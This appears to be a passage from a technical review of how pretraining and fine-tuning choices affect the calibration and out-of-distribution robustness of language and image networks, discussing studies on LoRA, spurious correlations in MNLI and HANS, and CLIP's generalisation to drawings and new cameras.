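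Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked confidence during fine-tuning in RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained language network. Confidence rises throughout fine-tuning, in both right and wrong answers. Accuracy also rises at first, and the ECE goes up or down depending on which of the two rises faster. Later, accuracy levels off, so the ECE climbs, as it does in long training from scratch.

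After fine-tuning on MNLI, T5 was right 86.5% of the time. Its average confidence was 96.5% in its right answers and 84.1% in its wrong ones. On ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool such networks, accuracy fell to 31.3%, and T5's average confidence was slightly higher in its wrong answers (86.4%) than in its right ones (83.8%). Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 8.4% to 2.8% on MNLI, but only from 54.3% to 44.2% on ANLI.

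Chen and colleagues also compared the pretrained T5 with a randomly initialised one and with older designs. Pretraining consistently raised confidence in wrong answers, which they present as evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that pretraining improves calibration. This is a poor test of that claim, because confidence in wrong answers can rise just because a network has become more accurate. If two perfectly calibrated networks each give all their answers the same confidence, one that is 95% accurate will be 95% confident in its mistakes, and one that is 60% accurate will be 60% confident in its mistakes. Their other finding, that the ECE rises once accuracy stops improving, is a stronger reason for caution, because the length of fine-tuning can then decide whether pretraining appears to help.

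### Lighter methods

Several methods limit how far fine-tuning can move a network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a table of weights $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

$$W = W_0 + UV$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and columns, it contains about 590,000 weights. If $U$ has eight columns and $V$ has eight rows, training changes only about 12,000. Adapters insert small trainable layers between the frozen ones. Mixout trains every weight but repeatedly resets a random selection of them to their pretrained values. Joint learning keeps training the network to fill in hidden words while it learns the task, and also trains it to match the original network's probabilities for those words.

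Guande He and colleagues tested these methods on the three tasks that Desai and Durrett had used. The table shows the ECE on familiar and then on shifted text, in percent, without temperature scaling:

| Method | Sentence comparison | Paraphrases | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 → 4.1 | 2.4 → 10.1 | 1.4 → 8.8 |
| Adapters | 1.3 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 9.8 | 3.3 → 11.1 |
| LoRA | 1.3 → 1.7 | 1.1 → 8.6 | 5.1 → 4.4 |
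| Mixout | 1.7 → 1.1 | 1.2 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 7.5 |
| Joint learning | 1.1 → 1.2 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 1.9 → 5.2 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA cut the ECE on sentence comparison by about two fifths on familiar text and by more than half on shifted text. It had little effect on the tweets and was much worse calibrated on familiar completion examples. It was also 2 to 4 points less accurate on familiar text. On completion, its accuracy dropped from 80% to 43% under shift while its ECE fell slightly. An underconfident network would show this pattern if the drop in accuracy offset its underconfidence, so the low ECE on shifted text probably owes little to preserved features. Chen and colleagues found that confidence grows with the number of trainable weights, so a method that trains few of them may improve calibration just by fitting the training data less closely.

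Joint learning gives better evidence. On the tweets, it cut the ECE from 10.1% to 1.3% with almost the same accuracy (86.5% against 86.2%), so fewer mistakes can't explain the gain. However, this version also penalised large values in the network's internal representations, which by itself tends to lower confidence. It also requires text like that used in pretraining.

### The recipe as part of the result

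The result of comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch depends on the fine-tuning recipe as well as the pretrained weights. In Kumar and colleagues' sketch task, the same pretrained weights gave between 55.5% and 80.7% accuracy on the shifted images, depending on how they were fine-tuned. A baseline trained from scratch that reached 65% would beat the lowest of these results but fall far below the highest.

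Small choices in fine-tuning also affect robustness. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network for ten passes with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. Accuracy on ImageNet differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. An engineer who chooses settings using familiar data can't see this difference and will often pick the less robust one.

Calibration is just as sensitive to the fine-tuning method. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort newsgroup posts by topic, using a tenth of the training data. With the ordinary loss, its ECE was 11.4%. Training on the Brier score with label smoothing lowered this to 6.6% and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point.

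Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their 2019 networks only briefly and gently, so they may have measured the gains before fine-tuning removed much of them. But fine-tuning can also help, as it did for OOD detection in Miyai and colleagues' test. A fairer comparison would report the spread of results across all the fine-tuning settings that do equally well on familiar data, and do the same for the network trained from scratch.

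## Under which kinds of shift does the gain disappear?

Careful fine-tuning can preserve some of a pretrained network's robustness, but on some shifts pretraining provides hardly any. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 ImageNet classifiers trained from scratch with 55 that were pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, none of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points, including the largest, which had a billion weights and had learned from 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, some of the pretrained networks were substantially more accurate than scratch-trained networks with equal ImageNet accuracy.

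Their explanation is that pretraining can help a classifier with inputs unlike any in its task data, but doesn't correct biases in those data.

### New inputs and new proportions

A shift is in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the training source. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A network can then classify most of the training images correctly by recognising carpets and grass. If most of the cats in the test set are outdoors, the network will often fail, even though the training set included outdoor cats. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general.

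An out-of-support shift, such as the change from daytime to night photographs, introduces inputs unlike those in the training data. The network can't learn from that data how to handle darkness, so what it learned in pretraining can help.

### What the starting weights still decide

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. It multiplies each input $x$ by weights $w$ to get a score $w^{\top}x$, then turns the score into a probability $1/(1+e^{-w^{\top}x})$ for one of two classes.

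The theorem makes two assumptions. The training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$, so there are directions in which they never vary. The training loss also has a minimum, which rules out classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly, because the weights would then keep growing. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

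Here $w^{*}$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the task data. The other term is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to $W$.

Each gradient descent step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Those inputs all lie in $W$, so no step can change the part of the weights orthogonal to $W$. Within $W$, the loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

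Take inputs with two coordinates, where the second is always 0 in training, and suppose that the best weight on the first is 2. This would happen, for example, if every training input were (1, 0) and 88% of them had the positive label. Two different starts then give:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, −0.2) | (2, −0.2) | 2 | −1.2 |

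Both classifiers assign (1, 0) a probability of 0.88. On (−0.5, 1), which has a nonzero second coordinate, their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.23, so they predict opposite classes.

We can't tell from the theorem which answer is right, and pretraining can give a network a harmful starting point as well as a helpful one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 largely ignored them.

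Deep networks also break the theorem's assumptions. They can fit the same training data in many ways, and their starting weights can influence which solution they reach. When He and colleagues trained on 1,000 COCO images, pretraining nearly tripled the detection score, although the theorem, taken literally, would mean that pretraining never changes accuracy on familiar data. The theorem therefore suggests a rule for deep networks but doesn't prove it.

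### Tints and upside-down pictures

To test the rule, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tint | in-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are four times rarer than the rest | the other 500 are rarer | in-support |
| New tint | no tint | random tint | out-of-support |
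| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

They trained a ViT from scratch for 100 passes and fitted the baseline to its accuracies between passes 50 and 85. They then fine-tuned two pretrained ViTs of the same size, one of which was CLIP. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to new tints and flipped pictures, but almost none to misleading tints or changed class frequencies. Training the last layer first, which had helped in Kumar and colleagues' tests, made no difference on the in-support shifts.

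In one of two exceptions, pretraining provided some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Tint and class differed in only the other 10%, so random tints were nearly new to the network. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped it learn more from those few images.

The other exception was a CLIP network whose last layer was initially built from the class names and which was then fine-tuned very little. It was robust even to misleading tints because it had not yet learned much from the biased data, but it was less accurate on both training-like and shifted images. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning erased CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. So the rule applies to networks that have fully learned the task data, and mixing in the original weights can avoid it.

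### Splitting natural shifts

Natural test sets usually contain both kinds of shift. Some drawings look almost like photographs, for instance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set, and used its probabilities to estimate how typical each picture $x$ is of ImageNet:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ImageNet}}(x)}{p_{\text{shifted}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ImageNet}\mid x)}{P(\text{shifted}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{shifted})}{P(\text{ImageNet})}$$

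The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two sets. If there are twice as many ImageNet pictures as drawings, and the classifier gives a drawing a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) × 0.5 = 0.06. Pictures with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support.

| Test set | In-support pictures | Out-of-support pictures | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
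| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | very little on either part |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | much higher on the out-of-support part |

The out-of-support pictures were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. When the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support pictures, the gains on Sketch and ImageNet-R shrank but stayed well above the in-support gains. However, the in-support part of Sketch has only 162 pictures, so a network's measured accuracy on it has a standard error of up to 4 points.

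ImageNet-V2 shows that the split can't predict a gain. The split put four fifths of the dataset's pictures in the out-of-support part, but pretraining hardly helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these pictures are harder but don't require much extrapolation. The two parts are difficult to tell apart by eye. A classifier can separate two photo collections by details unrelated to why other networks fail on them.

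### When the training data contain counterexamples

Rare counterexamples also matter in text. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied a shortcut in MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. When the second sentence uses only words from the first, the answer is usually yes. But "The lawyer who met the judge left early" doesn't imply "The judge left early". The HANS test contains such pairs, and guessing gets about 50% of them right. PAWS is a similar test for detecting duplicate questions, with pairs that share their words but differ in meaning.

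Tu and colleagues included a BERT with random starting weights, a comparison missing from many studies of text. The accuracies are in percent:

| Network | MNLI | HANS | Duplicate questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random start | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
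| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS. The randomly initialized model is a weak baseline because it was trained with the same small step size as fine-tuning. But higher MNLI accuracy alone would probably not have helped it on HANS, since ESIM, an older design, reached 78.1% on MNLI but only 49.1% on HANS.

Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples completely contradict the shortcut. To test whether the pretrained networks were learning from such examples, the researchers took the pairs where the answer was no and removed those with the most shared words. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained networks did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm.

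These rare examples take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes over the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness faded during long fine-tuning on images, but here more fine-tuning helped because the task data contained the corrective examples.

Networks need more counterexamples to do well on PAWS than on HANS. The duplicate-question data contain only 247 counterexamples, and PAWS sentences are longer and more complex. When Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on examples from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with 11,990 examples.

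Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the HANS result resembles their 90% tint experiment. In their view, the counterexamples are so rare that the shift is almost out-of-support, and pretraining helps the network extrapolate from them without removing the bias. Tu and colleagues, however, say that pretraining does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns. Their removal experiment supports this, since taking out the counterexamples eliminated the gain even though it made the HANS pairs less like the training data.

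The two-coordinate example suggests how both groups could be right. The first coordinate of the input (−0.5, 1) contributes −1 whatever the starting weights, so the starting weight on the second coordinate must exceed 1 to reverse the answer. Similarly, shared words in MNLI are a strong sign of "yes", and without counterexamples BERT's knowledge of grammar may be too weak to outweigh that sign. A bias in the task data can outweigh what pretraining provides even on an out-of-support input.

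### Correcting the bias separately

If pretraining and bias correction fix different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training networks on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and testing them on images from 2016 and 2017. They scored each network by its accuracy in the region where it did worst, so to score well a network had to handle both later years and regions that were rare in the training data.

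To correct the regional bias, they retrained only the last layer on data in which every region had equal weight. This method and CLIP pretraining each gave some effective robustness over a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and combining them gave the most. Over 64 runs, the two methods corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the images that either did. The data for retraining the last layer came from outside the training distribution, so some of that method's benefit may come from the extra data rather than the balancing.

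In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the training images had misleading tints and the test images had added black borders. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy under shift but not the highest effective robustness. Every test image had both problems, and the two methods corrected more of the same images.

An experiment on hair colour removed the bias from the task data instead. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut and misclassify blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of four groups (blond or not, male or female).

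Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a training set of 64 pictures: 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each, in which an image-editing network had changed the hair to the other class. They kept only the changes within the hair, so both classes had the same mix of ages, faces and hairstyles. A CLIP network fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and robust. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures also became more robust but remained much less accurate, even with many more examples.

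The edited set contains no men, which removes the bias but leaves men outside the support of the training data. The pretrained network generalized from women to men better than the networks trained from scratch. Selecting equal numbers of blond and non-blond women, without any editing, also worked, though less well. An engineer with a biased dataset may therefore gain more from a small balanced selection than from a larger pretrained network.

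### Were the new styles really new?

Drawings are outside the support of ImageNet's photographs, but not of the web images that CLIP learned from. Pretraining may have helped on ImageNet Sketch only because the pretraining data included drawings. Overlap between the pretraining data and the "unknown" classes can similarly inflate OOD detection scores.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first removed close matches to the test pictures from their training data. The data combined ImageNet with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The full LAION collection contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. For each test drawing, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet training picture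 and deleted every LAION picture that resembled the drawing more closely.

Removing close matches to the test images cut 8.3 million pictures from the training data. A CLIP network trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8% on Sketch without fine-tuning, down from 50.2% with the full data. An ImageNet-only network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and the researchers credited the scale and diversity of its data.

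But deleting the drawings most like the test pictures left many other drawings in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a second study by the same team, tested for this. The team labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to find the renditions left in the training set from a version of the earlier experiment. That version had removed close matches to six test sets at once, but its training set still contained at least about 11 million renditions.

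They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs, and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets. The accuracies are in percent:

| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
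| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When the training set contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs didn't fall. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that a CLIP network trained on one style generalises to other styles about as poorly as ImageNet networks do, which they say directly challenges their earlier paper.

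To exclude renditions reliably, the filter also discarded more than half of the photographs in LAION, so the photographs it kept may be less varied than usual. Reduced variety can't explain much of the gap, because replacing 13 million of the kept photographs with renditions closed it. Photographs also helped a little, since networks that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

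### Images that CLIP already understands

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for signs of the same dependence after fine-tuning. They used five datasets, each with images from several styles or sources, and fine-tuned CLIP on all but one style or source, which they kept for testing. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's embedding of each test image matched its embedding of the correct label. This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the test image's similarity to its nearest pretraining image did.

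They removed test images with very low alignment scores, which often had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text. They then split the remaining images at a score of 0.21. The table shows average accuracies in percent. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method designed to keep the model close to CLIP, partly by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

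| Network | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the test style as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood scored 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images. More than half of that difference arises because these images are harder, since even the network trained on the test style scored 15.2 points lower on them. In many of them, the object is small or the background is distracting. The researchers chose the threshold between the two groups by looking at where accuracy starts to rise, which makes the groups look more distinct.

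The rest of the difference depends heavily on one collection of wildlife-camera photos of animals at different locations. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood reached 19.9%, while the network trained on the test locations reached 83.2%. Across the other four collections, CLIPood trailed that network by an average of 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 points on poorly aligned ones.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely mostly on what CLIP learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. They didn't test a network trained from scratch, so their results don't establish that pretraining gives no benefit on the poorly aligned images. A high alignment score also means only that CLIP matches an image well to its label, not that CLIP's pretraining data included similar images.

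### Gains without matching content

Wildlife cameras also provide the best evidence that pretraining data don't have to resemble the task. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, fine-tuned networks on 129,809 pictures of 182 animal species and tested them on pictures from new cameras. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had clear effective robustness over those trained from scratch. The researchers then changed the pretraining set to find out what mattered:

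| Pretraining set | Effect on robustness to new cameras |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ImageNet pictures | about the same as training from scratch |
| 25,000 ImageNet pictures | clear gain |
| All of ImageNet, with 5 broad labels instead of 1,000 | smaller gain than with 1,000 labels |
| ImageNet's animals only, or its objects only | equal gains |
| Computer-generated fractal patterns | smaller gain than with photographs |
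| 150,000 pictures from an image generator | same gain as with 150,000 photographs |

The number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Using fewer subclasses in each class, with the total number of images unchanged, had no effect. CLIP networks, some pretrained on 400 million images, showed the same relationship between accuracy on familiar cameras and accuracy on new ones as networks pretrained on ImageNet. They could be more accurate on new cameras, but only by as much as their accuracy on familiar cameras would predict.

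Coverage can't explain why pretraining on fractals helps a network recognise animals in new places. Pretraining must also provide something more general, such as features that respond to shapes and edges in many kinds of light. The drawing experiments may have turned out differently because a drawing changes the appearance of the object itself, while a new camera changes the background and lighting around animals that the network has already learned from the task data. The CLIP networks in the drawing experiments also had no fine-tuning, so they could only have learned the classes from pretraining.

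Nobody can yet predict under which out-of-support shifts pretraining will help. Ramanujan and colleagues note that fine-tuned networks don't show the separate, more robust trend on the satellite images that they show on the wildlife camera images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find some effective robustness on the satellite images, but they used CLIP weights and measured accuracy in the worst region. On DomainNet, the collection of photographs, paintings and other styles, pretraining produced a separate trend for only some pairs of training and test styles.

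### Making a style new again

Web collections now contain so many kinds of image that researchers have to construct new ones. LAION-C, for example, uses distortions designed to be rare even on the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead uses unlearning to make CLIP forget some styles before testing it on them. Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained network. The paper also proposes a fine-tuning method that uses artificial styles produced by an image generator and aims to make CLIP more robust to styles it has never seen.

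Unlearning is convenient because it starts from an existing network, but it may leave related knowledge behind, just as deleting the closest matches to the test drawings left millions of others. Retraining on filtered pictures is a stricter test, but it requires a classifier that reliably recognises the excluded style, and it took Mayilvahanan and colleagues several days on four or eight processors for each CLIP network.
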